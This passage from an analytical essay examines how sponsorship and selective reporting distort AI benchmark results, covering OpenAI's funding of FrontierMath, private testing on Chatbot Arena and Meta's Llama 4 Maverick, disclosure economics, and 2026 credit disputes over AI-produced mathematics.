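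Epoch AI was still preparing its held-out set when the controversy broke. It planned to give OpenAI the statements of the 50 problems but not the solutions. The economist Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that this was weaker than Glazer's earlier promise of a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. Romer had a point, because although withholding the solutions prevents accidental training on them, a company determined to cheat could afford to pay mathematicians to solve the problems. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so all 50 would take perhaps 50 to 100 days of work. There is no sign that OpenAI paid anyone to do this.

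Epoch AI published its own results for o3 on 18 April 2025, after OpenAI released the model. The model scored about 10%. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that this was well below OpenAI's original figure.

A change in the problems might explain part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. Epoch AI used 290 private problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, while OpenAI had used 180. OpenAI's score corresponds to about 45 correct answers out of 180, and Epoch AI's to about 29 out of 290. If the larger set included nearly all of the older problems, o3 solved fewer of them in April than OpenAI had reported in December, even if all its correct answers were to older problems. The model or the way it was run must also have contributed to the gap. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and OpenAI had since tuned the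 released version for speed and everyday use.

The lower score is weak evidence that OpenAI did not cheat, although some people take it as a sign that the company did. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in Epoch AI's run too, so a model that had memorised their answers should have done well in April, but the released o3 failed about nine in ten. The December version is harder to judge because outsiders could not run it. The fairest criticism is that buyers saw a score of 25% in December and got a model that scored 10% in April.

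Later models have scored far higher than the original result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath. The same model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems, which had no answer key to leak.

### Ownership and confidentiality

The owner of a test's questions decides who else can examine them. In May 2026, Epoch AI disclosed in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

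Those errors don't show that OpenAI's money biased anything, and any secret benchmark is hard for outsiders to check. But under the 2024 terms, Epoch AI would have needed OpenAI's permission even to show the private problems to an independent panel. Such a requirement can limit scrutiny even if the owner would agree, because the organiser may never ask.

The errors could also help detect contamination. Where the official answer was wrong, a model that worked the problem out would usually give a different answer, while a model that had learned the official answers would tend to repeat the mistake.

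Unlike secrecy about a test's questions, which protects the test, secrecy about its funding mainly protects the sponsor. A sponsor can have ordinary commercial reasons for it, such as keeping an unreleased product quiet, and confidentiality clauses are common in business contracts. The clause in Epoch AI's agreement therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI planned to mislead anyone, but it did mislead readers. For more than six weeks, those who thought FrontierMath was an independent test had no reason to ask what OpenAI could see, and the first high score came out on the day the funding became public.

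Epoch AI now states on its FrontierMath pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and it links to a conflict-of-interest statement. This disclosure is an improvement because it helps readers decide how much weight to give OpenAI's scores, but it doesn't change who owns the problems. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues recommend evaluating AI systems outside the leading AI companies, with held-out questions under strict access controls. They name Epoch AI among the organisations already doing some of this work. FrontierMath met the first condition from the start, since Epoch AI is a separate organisation, but OpenAI's access meant it only partly met the second.

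### The hope of further work

After the first 300 problems, OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI to write a harder set. An organiser in that position has a reason to keep its customer happy, even if the customer asks for nothing. It may accept a clause it dislikes or wait an extra week for permission to publish. Besiroglu's remark that Epoch AI should have pushed harder fits this pattern, although a small organisation's inexperience with such contracts could explain it equally well.

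A sponsor can influence a test without anyone acting in bad faith. The sponsor may know nothing about the organiser's worries, and the organiser may believe it would have made the same decisions anyway. Some organisers, including ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, set rules for their sponsors in advance.

One later result suggests that Epoch AI has not simply favoured its customer, OpenAI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. No model met it, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out well below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Because the grading was done by hand, an organiser that wanted to please OpenAI could easily have narrowed the gap by grading Astra generously.

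But this is a single study, and we can't tell from it how Epoch AI would have graded the models if OpenAI had never paid it. Even with a small bias towards OpenAI, Epoch AI could have placed OpenAI's model far behind. After the FrontierMath controversy, it might also have graded its sponsor more harshly to show its independence, perhaps without noticing. The ranking isn't stable either. In a similar round a month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave the two companies' leading models the same average score, 65%. That round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, so a few grades could have changed the order. The study also covered office work, so it doesn't show how Epoch AI handled a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had commissioned.

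### What medicine has found about funding and results

Medical researchers have for decades looked beyond single cases by counting many of them. The best evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical research. They collected 75 papers, each comparing drug or device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other funding, and combined the results where the data allowed.

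Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the treatment worked. If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions matched their results less often, with a ratio of 0.83, so some of the difference in conclusions came from how the researchers described their findings. For harmful side effects, the ratio was 1.37, but the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show a difference in either direction.

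Poor technique doesn't seem to be the cause. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. But those checks cover how researchers carry out a study, so a study can pass them even if it compares a new drug with a weak rival or a badly chosen dose.

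Lundh and colleagues conclude that company sponsorship leads to more favourable results. That is plausible, but the comparison alone can't establish it, because nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. Companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, in which case the sponsored drugs would be better on average. They may also leave disappointing trials unpublished, which would make the published results more favourable even if every trial was well designed.

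Trials that compare two companies' drugs directly help to separate these explanations. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined such trials for newer antipsychotic drugs and found that 90% of the company-sponsored reports favoured the sponsor's own drug. They called their paper *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. The winner changes with the sponsor, so differences in drug quality can't easily explain the pattern. Choices about doses, patients, measures or publication probably account for much of it.

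The lesson about comparison groups applies directly to AI. Comparing a model with a doctor who has no textbook can make the model look better, much as comparing a new drug with a poor dose of its rival can, whether or not anyone chose the comparison for that reason. The innocent explanation for good results also applies. A company will often pay for a test when it thinks its model is ready to pass, so a good result may partly reflect when the test was run.

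The 1.27 ratio can't be used to correct an AI company's score for sponsorship, because it compares how often studies were favourable, not how large their results were, and it comes from a different field. AI tests have some safeguards that drug trials lack. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can rerun many tests in days and at modest cost, as Epoch AI did with o3, while repeating a large drug trial can take years. A benchmark such as FrontierMath also scores many companies' models under the same rules.

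In other respects AI tests are easier to distort than drug trials, because a model can memorise the answer key and a company can change its model between the test and the sale. Making such a change to a medicine would be a serious matter.

To do a study like Lundh and colleagues' on AI, researchers would have to record, for each of many tests, who paid for it, who saw the questions and who chose the comparison. The most useful measure would be whether a company's models rank higher on tests it funded than on independent tests of the same skill.

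## Selective reporting: how true results can mislead

A company with no influence over a test's design can still choose which results people see. Selective reporting means publishing some runs, measures or models and leaving out others because of how they turned out. Every published number may be correct, but readers usually don't know how many attempts, problems or model versions the reported successes came from.

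### The best of many versions

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model on 100 questions each. Each version can answer half of all such questions, so its expected score is 50%. Luck shifts the scores with a standard deviation (the typical size of the random error) of 5 percentage points. The company then publishes only the highest score.

If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the expected highest score is μ + cσ, where μ is the true level, σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and c depends only on how many versions the company tested.

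| Versions tested | c | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 53% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 58% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 60% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 61% |

The company would publish about 60% for a model that is no better than a rival's 50% model. If it tested the winner again on new questions, the score would probably fall to about 50%. A longer test reduces the effect. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is only 1.6 points and the best of 27 versions scores about 53%. The effect is also smaller when the versions are closely related, because they tend to get the same questions right, so their scores differ less by chance.

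The same thing can happen over time. In their simulation of the industry, Dave and colleagues set a model's published score to the highest of all its noisy measurements so far, so it can rise but never fall. After 27 measurements of an unchanged model, the published score would be about two standard deviations too high. They assumed this publishing rule rather than observing it, but the assumption is reasonable, since companies have little reason to announce a worse result from a repeat test.

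### One success in many attempts

Suppose a system solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. If the company runs it 50 times, the chance of at least one success is about 92% (1 − 0.95^50). After one success, the company can truthfully announce that its system solved the problem, even though a customer who tries once has a 95% chance of failing.

Leaving out the number of attempts matters more when the right answer is hard to recognise. If software can check the answers, failures use up only computing time, and a system that finds one good answer in 50 may be very useful. But a doctor who receives 50 diagnoses and can't tell which is correct has gained very little. Readers also need the number of attempts to work out the price of a success. If each attempt costs $20 and one in 20 succeeds, each success costs $400 on average.

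The arithmetic is similar when a company tries many problems once each. A system with a 5% chance of solving each of 50 problems should solve two or three, and if the company announces only those, readers won't learn about the other 47 or so. Mathematicians have complained about AI companies' unreported attempts at open problems.

### When silence should count as bad news

Readers could in principle protect themselves by treating a missing score as a bad one. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out this argument in 1981. Suppose every seller has a score between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely, and buyers know this. Publishing the score is free, and sellers can withhold it but can't lie about it.

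If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume an average score of 50. Sellers with scores above 50 would then gain by publishing. Buyers would work out that the remaining silent sellers averaged 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and then those above 12.5. This continues until only a seller with the lowest possible score has nothing to gain by publishing. Buyers can therefore assume that any silent seller has the lowest score, so sellers gain nothing by hiding a result.

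Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why this reasoning can fail. If the audience can't tell whether a test took place, a company with a bad score can pass for one that never ran the test. Let q be the chance that no test took place, and let t be the score that buyers assign to a silent company. A company with a score below t does better to hide it. Buyers know this, so they average the two kinds of silent company, those with no score (which would have averaged 50) and those hiding a score below t (which average t/2):

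t = [50q + (1 − q)(t/100)(t/2)] / [q + (1 − q)(t/100)]

The solution is t = 100√q / (1 + √q).

| Chance that no test took place (q) | Companies hide scores below | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 71 |
| 0.2 | 31 | 65 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 55 |
| 0 | None hidden | 50 |

The true average is 50 in every row. When q is 0.5, buyers treat a silent company as if it had scored 41. This overrates the companies hiding a result, which average about 21, and underrates those that never ran the test. Even a 1% doubt about whether a company ran the test lets some companies hide poor results. The calculation assumes that buyers notice the silence and reason correctly about it, and companies can hide more if they don't.

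In AI, q varies a lot between tests. It is low for a well-known public benchmark that costs little to run. If a company launches a programming model without a score on the leading programming benchmark, it has almost certainly seen that score, and readers should treat the omission as a bad sign. For a test that hardly anyone knows about, q is high, but registering tests publicly before they start can lower it.

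### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about hidden scores concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength π(i) and estimates the chance that i beats j as π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)). On the site's points scale, a 100-point lead means people are expected to prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

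Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million of these contests from between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Most of their data came from records that the site's operator, LMArena, had released. Those records leave out contests involving unreleased models, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 contests from the live site between January and March 2025. They asked anonymous models who had made them. Models sometimes get this wrong, so the counts are estimates.

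"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on the Chatbot Arena rankings, found that companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the ratings privately and release whichever version they liked. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. They acknowledge that Meta stands out because their three months of data happened to coincide with its launch.

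Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest. They began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. Cohere's newest model ranked 19th when The Logic covered the study. The other researchers came from universities and a non-profit institute.

To see how much a company could gain from private testing, the researchers entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

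LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error for the identical copies, about 20 points each, overlap. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can enter two copies and publish the better rating gains from that noise. The gap between the two different versions is somewhat larger than chance usually produces, so one of them probably did suit the site's voters better.

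### How large is the advantage?

The study also simulates what happens when a company tests more versions, but the results are hard to use. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20. More versions can't produce a smaller gain unless something else in the calculation has changed.

LMArena estimates that choosing the best of 50 versions, each with 3,000 votes, adds about 11 points to a rating, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. A rough check supports the estimate. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the random error in a rating is about 6 points. The highest of 50 such ratings should exceed the true one by about 2.25 times that on average, or about 14 points, so luck alone could not plausibly add 100 points.

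LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains the disagreement by separating two effects that the simulation combines. A company may pick a version that is truly better, or one that was just lucky. LMArena argues that picking a better version is no problem, because a benchmark should help people find the best model, and that fresh votes remove the effect of luck.

LMArena has the stronger argument about the size of the effect. But even 11 points can matter in a crowded ranking, since two identical copies of one model scored 17 points apart with four other models between them. LMArena's defence of picking the better version also holds only if the company releases the version it picked and if a version that wins more votes is also better for customers.

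Singh and colleagues tested the second condition indirectly. Companies receive conversations from the site when they test models there, and testing more versions brings in more conversations. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 29.7%. Old data helps with new contests because people repeat prompts. In the researchers' sample, 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

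They then trained three copies of a small model on data that was 0%, 30% and 70% from Arena. An AI judge compared each copy with a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions taken from the site.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objects that a fixed test with an AI judge is not the Arena, and the 112% does not measure a gain on the public leaderboard. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at answering Arena-style questions while its score on a general knowledge test stays flat or falls slightly.

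### Who knew about private testing?

LMArena denies that it favoured large companies. It says that any developer may enter as many versions as the site can handle, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. But it promised to "explicitly state" in future that everyone may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear. If so, companies that knew about the option could have had an advantage.

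Another of LMArena's objections comes from a difference in definitions. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting 8.8%, but the researchers' figure covered only fully open-source models. Adding their separate figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's own.

The researchers never saw the ratings of Meta's 27 versions. They showed that a company could pick its luckiest or most popular version and that Meta had many to choose from, but they did not show how Meta chose. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes the ranking as "frequently manipulated" by powerful companies, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

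### What the site changed

Singh and colleagues' most urgent recommendation was to publish every score, including those of private versions. They also proposed a public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time for each company, and a full list of retired models. By their count, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the rating it earned on older questions, even though the questions people ask change over time.

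LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* says that a public list of retired models began in June 2025, and promises that the site will share all the votes behind the leaderboard from July. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), promises only "a fraction of the data collected", though it says people can still use that data to audit the rankings.

LMArena now marks a score as preliminary if the votes came in before the model's release, and removes the label after enough new votes. This is the right remedy for luck, because new votes correct a score that was too high by chance. With the minimum of 1,000 votes, a rating has a random error of about 11 points, so the top scorer among 27 equally good versions would at first be rated about 22 points too high. The rule is also broader than LMArena's first proposal, which would have applied only to companies that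 tested more than 10 versions at once.

A company that launches a model early on the site must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. In April 2026 companies could still choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. Arena's policy in force by October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer includes that permission.

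Arena has not adopted the most important recommendation. It still lets companies test several versions, with no published limit, and gives them the results privately. Arena argues that AI companies test many variations in private anyway, and that its site lets the public take part. That is a fair reason to allow private testing, but the public only votes and doesn't learn how the losing versions did.

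### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it publicized a test score for a different version of one model, Maverick, from the one people could download. The announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put Maverick second on the leaderboard. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the site, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

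LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. When LMArena adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the model fell from second to fifth. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version was customised to appeal to human voters, and promised to update its own policies.

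Luck probably contributed only a little to the version's high rank. Its name included the date 03-26, so it may well have been one of the 27 versions that Singh and colleagues counted that month, but picking the best of 27 equal versions would add only a few places. Meta had built a model to please voters, which is legitimate for a chatbot. The problem was that people who downloaded Maverick because of its rank got a different model. However, the fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because often very few points separated neighbouring models.

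Some critics went further and accused Meta of training on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, replied that this was "simply not true" and blamed uneven early results on services that had not yet set the models up properly. His explanation may account for some of the poor results on other websites, but not for the Arena score, because Meta had described the version tested there as experimental.

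Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview. LeCun held a senior post and had no obvious reason to invent the story, but he had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also openly critical of Meta's new AI leadership and was leaving to start a company based on a rival approach.

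His remark is therefore probably second-hand. It adds little about the Arena, where the use of a special version was already public. If he meant that Meta also swapped models on other benchmarks, that would be new and more serious, but one sentence in an interview is weak evidence for it. Branford and Kraft treat the remark as an admission of manipulation, but it is too weak to support that reading.

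### Choosing the test, the settings and the rivals

A company can report selectively even if it tests only one version of a model. Wohnig and colleagues warn that developers can create an illusion of all-round ability by highlighting the groups of tasks on which a model does well. If two equally good models take 20 benchmarks and each comes first on 10, each company can publish an accurate chart of its own model's 10 wins. Readers can check whether a company reports the same benchmarks at every launch. If a benchmark disappears, it may have become too easy, or the new model may have done badly on it.

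A company can also pick the more flattering of two related measures. Meta advertised that Scout, another Llama 4 model, could accept 10 million tokens (pieces of words) at once. This describes how much text the model can take in, not how much it can follow. On a test of understanding long stories run by the website Fiction.live, Scout answered 15.6% of questions correctly at 120,000 tokens, compared with 28.1% for Maverick and 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fiction.live argues that other long-text tests mostly measure whether a model can find a passage, though a customer with a search task might reasonably care more about those tests.

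Prompts and scoring rules can change results too. The testing company Artificial Analysis at first rejected multiple-choice answers that Llama 4 models phrased as "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, Llama 4 Scout's score on the company's overall index rose from 36 to 43, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 49 to 50. A developer can gain several points without making its model more capable if it adjusts the prompt until its own model's answers are in the right format, then tests rivals with a standard prompt.

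Unequal computing budgets can have a larger effect. If system A has a 5% chance of solving each benchmark problem per attempt and system B has a 60% chance, A scores about 92% with 50 attempts at each problem, while B scores 60% with one. With one attempt each, B solves 12 times as many problems as A. Real benchmarks are less extreme, because there are some problems a system can't solve however often it tries. But a chart that leaves out the number of attempts can still rank systems in the opposite order from the one a customer with a limited budget would find.

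The choice of rivals also matters. Meta's announcement compared Maverick with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 but not with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which testers were already using that week. The omission is easy to defend because Meta was selling Maverick as a cheap model, and buyers of cheap models mostly compare them with one another. It would be harder to defend in a claim to have the best model overall.

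### Company scores and independent scores

The obvious way to measure selective reporting is to compare companies' own scores with those of outside testers. Few broad measurements of this gap exist, and most of the evidence comes from single cases. The largest gap among the cases here is for OpenAI's o3, which scored 25% on FrontierMath in the company's own testing and about 10% when Epoch AI tested the released version.

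Such gaps are hard to interpret because the error may be the outside tester's. Before Artificial Analysis changed its scoring rule, anyone comparing its results with Meta's would have concluded that Meta overstated Scout's abilities, when part of the difference came from that rule.

A better study would rerun the test on the version customers can use, with the company's stated prompt, number of attempts and computing budget, and then change one setting at a time. Any gap between the first rerun and the reported score would reflect luck, selection, mistakes or an unannounced change to the model, while later differences would show how much each setting contributed. The study would also need to cover many models. If the companies had reported ordinary single runs, the reruns should score higher about as often as lower, but if they had reported the best of many runs, most reruns would score lower,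 even though every original score was real.

### Is a launch post a scientific paper?

Companies can reply that people are judging advertisements by the standards of research. They can argue that a launch post has to be short, that its readers know the author is selling something, and that technical details belong elsewhere. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of Meta's models, supports part of this defence. It classes the 1417 rating and the "best in its class" claims as marketing, to be interpreted separately from the benchmark tables in the model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. Meta also used the word "experimental" in the announcement.

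The defence works well for omissions that outsiders can fix. If a company leaves out a rival's score or a public benchmark, a journalist can look up the score or pay to run the benchmark, and competitors have an incentive to advertise what is missing. Readers also expect a seller to lead with its best results.

Scepticism doesn't protect readers well when only the company has the missing facts. Customers can't find out how many versions a company tried, how many attempts failed or how a withdrawn version scored. Even a sceptical reader who knows that a post is an advertisement can't tell whether to discount a rating by 2 points or 20. Lack of space doesn't excuse leaving these facts out, since "the best of 27 versions we tested" takes only seven words.

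Consumer law in the United States and the European Union can treat an advertisement as misleading even when every statement in it is literally true. By that standard, the word "experimental" was a real but weak disclosure. Attentive readers could tell from it that Meta had tested a special version, but not that the Maverick they could download would give noticeably different answers.

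## Contests and announcements made for publicity: the dispute in mathematics

Readers of a launch post often can't check its numbers, whereas anyone with the skill can check a mathematical proof. Even so, AI companies and mathematicians spent much of 2026 arguing about results that were correct. They disagreed about when the companies announced the results, how the companies described them and who deserved the credit.

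### Two gold medals in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, a pupil needed 35 of the 42 points for a gold medal. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave the problems to an unreleased model. Both models solved five problems and failed the sixth, so both companies reported 35 points.

Google DeepMind arranged for the contest's own markers to grade its model's answers by the same criteria as the pupils' answers, while OpenAI chose three former medallists, who graded the proofs separately and then agreed on the scores. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's team, objected that nobody could claim a medal without using the official marking guidelines, which the organisers keep to themselves. Luong worked for a competitor, but he was right that one lost point would have turned gold into silver. OpenAI published its proofs, which protects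 well against a false claim to have solved a problem but is less help in deciding whether a strict marker would have taken off a point for a skipped step.

The companies also disagreed about timing. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, just after the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. The organisers had reportedly asked AI companies to wait a week so that the pupils would get the attention first. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had not been working with the organisers, and that the one organiser he told beforehand had asked only that it wait until the ceremony was over. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had respected the organisers' request and announced once it had permission.

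Both accounts may be true. But the company that stayed outside the official process got headlines before the one that had its answers officially graded, though their scores were the same. A waiting period that binds only companies that cooperate gives other companies a reason to stay outside the official process.

### Ten results for $2,000

According to SiliconANGLE, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in an October 2025 post that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in the literature. The website had listed the problems as open because Bloom didn't know about those papers. Finding them was useful, but it wasn't what Weil had announced, and he deleted the post.

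The results OpenAI released in early August 2026 were new. An internal version of its Astra model had settled or advanced ten open problems. One was how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. Another was whether every group (an algebraic structure that describes symmetries) is "sofic", meaning roughly that simpler groups can approximate it. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the computing needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 at list price. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help. The model then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. OpenAI also released the model's account of how it had reached each solution.

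Mathematicians complained about how earlier work was treated. OpenAI's first version of the announcement said the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". But Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016. Miller said the paper presented the argument as its own. The key step in the result on groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the new proof creative.

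Miller called the omissions deliberate and said they pointed to research misconduct. A missing citation alone doesn't prove such a serious charge. A model can reproduce an argument from its training data without any record of the source, and the people preparing the manuscript may not recognise it. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit others in the paper. He blamed "the big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible".

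OpenAI changed the wording and promised small updates to the paper. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company takes responsibility for the results' correctness and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians. Human mathematicians also add missing citations when colleagues point them out, but usually before a press release goes out. OpenAI made its corrections after the public had heard that its model had broken long deadlocks on ten problems. The corrections did not make the theorems any less true, but at least two of the problems had been closer to a solution than the announcement implied, so the model's contribution was smaller than it had appeared.

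The published $2,000 figure leaves out OpenAI's failed attempts at other major problems. Brown acknowledged those attempts but didn't say how many there were, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then said that Claude Fable, a model already on sale, had reproduced about half of the ten results within 24 hours, without internet access. If so, OpenAI's unreleased model was less exceptional than it appeared. Anthropic also stood to gain from that conclusion. Its test was easier in one respect, because OpenAI had already picked out ten problems that a model could solve, so Fable spent no time on the ones Astra had failed to solve.

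### The Navier–Stokes proof

In the next announcement, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI said it had proved, and checked in Lean, that a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up" under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In a blow-up, the flow's speed becomes infinite at some point. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether this could happen, and the question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

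OpenAI's public post, which Smithsonian Magazine reproduced, credited the theorem to a group of agents running on a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The announcement therefore also publicized a product that customers couldn't yet buy.

On 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Alpöge had produced a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Researchers regard this as a step towards solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress during the previous week and used the same method to get to the larger problem first.

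According to OpenAI's account in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company set its new model to work on the remaining Millennium problems on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two had been solved. It used about 10,000 agents and spent "millions of dollars" on computing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the rumours concerned Anthropic's models and that his company was curious whether its own could do the same.

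Both sides agree that news of a rival prompted the effort, but they disagree about whether it also supplied the method. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, said the company's model had solved the Euler problem in a completely different way from Buckmaster and Alpöge. He acknowledged that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method to theirs, and that the model had developed it over the weekend of 5 and 6 September, after Buckmaster says the news reached OpenAI. But he denied that anyone had given the model the pair's prompts or proofs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Altman, by contrast, wrote that the two approaches appeared to be different.

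The similarity could be innocent. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach, known as forcing, before either OpenAI or Buckmaster and Alpöge used it, so a capable model could have found it in the literature without a hint. A hint would still have been valuable, because knowing which of many approaches is about to work saves a great deal of searching. Outsiders can't tell from the finished proof whether there was a hint.

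Buckmaster also asked whether his private work in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had played a role. OpenAI said it hadn't looked at the pair's data while working on the proof. It called an indirect link unlikely but couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. The answer is candid, but uncomfortable for any researcher who tries out unpublished ideas in a chatbot. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data, and people with personal accounts can opt out.

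Buckmaster's most personal allegations were that Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because he worked for Anthropic, and had asked "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster threatened to go public. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing, and these claims rest on Buckmaster's account. If the first is true, Alpöge nearly lost authorship of a piece of mathematics because of commercial rivalry. Alpöge also had a conflict of interest, since Anthropic would have benefited from reaching the result first.

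OpenAI says it won't claim the $1 million prize, which was less than the company had spent on computing. It presents the proof as evidence of how quickly its systems are improving. IBM reasoned similarly in 1997, when the prize fund was tiny compared with the value of the publicity. OpenAI's spending did produce a solution to a famous problem, and no public funder was offering 10,000 agents to work on it. But the timing depended on the competition between two companies, and mathematicians who had spent years on the approach learned of the result at the same time as everyone else. Córdoba said he and his colleagues were "a little bit in shock".

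### Hundreds of papers at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers, arranged in 372 groups of related results. This time it also disclosed how many problems it had set the model, which was about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group corresponds roughly to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that almost every result came from a single agent given a single prompt. These details make the release far more useful to readers than the August announcement, because they show how often the model failed and how much help it needed. They also made the results more impressive, so in this case OpenAI's honesty helped its publicity.

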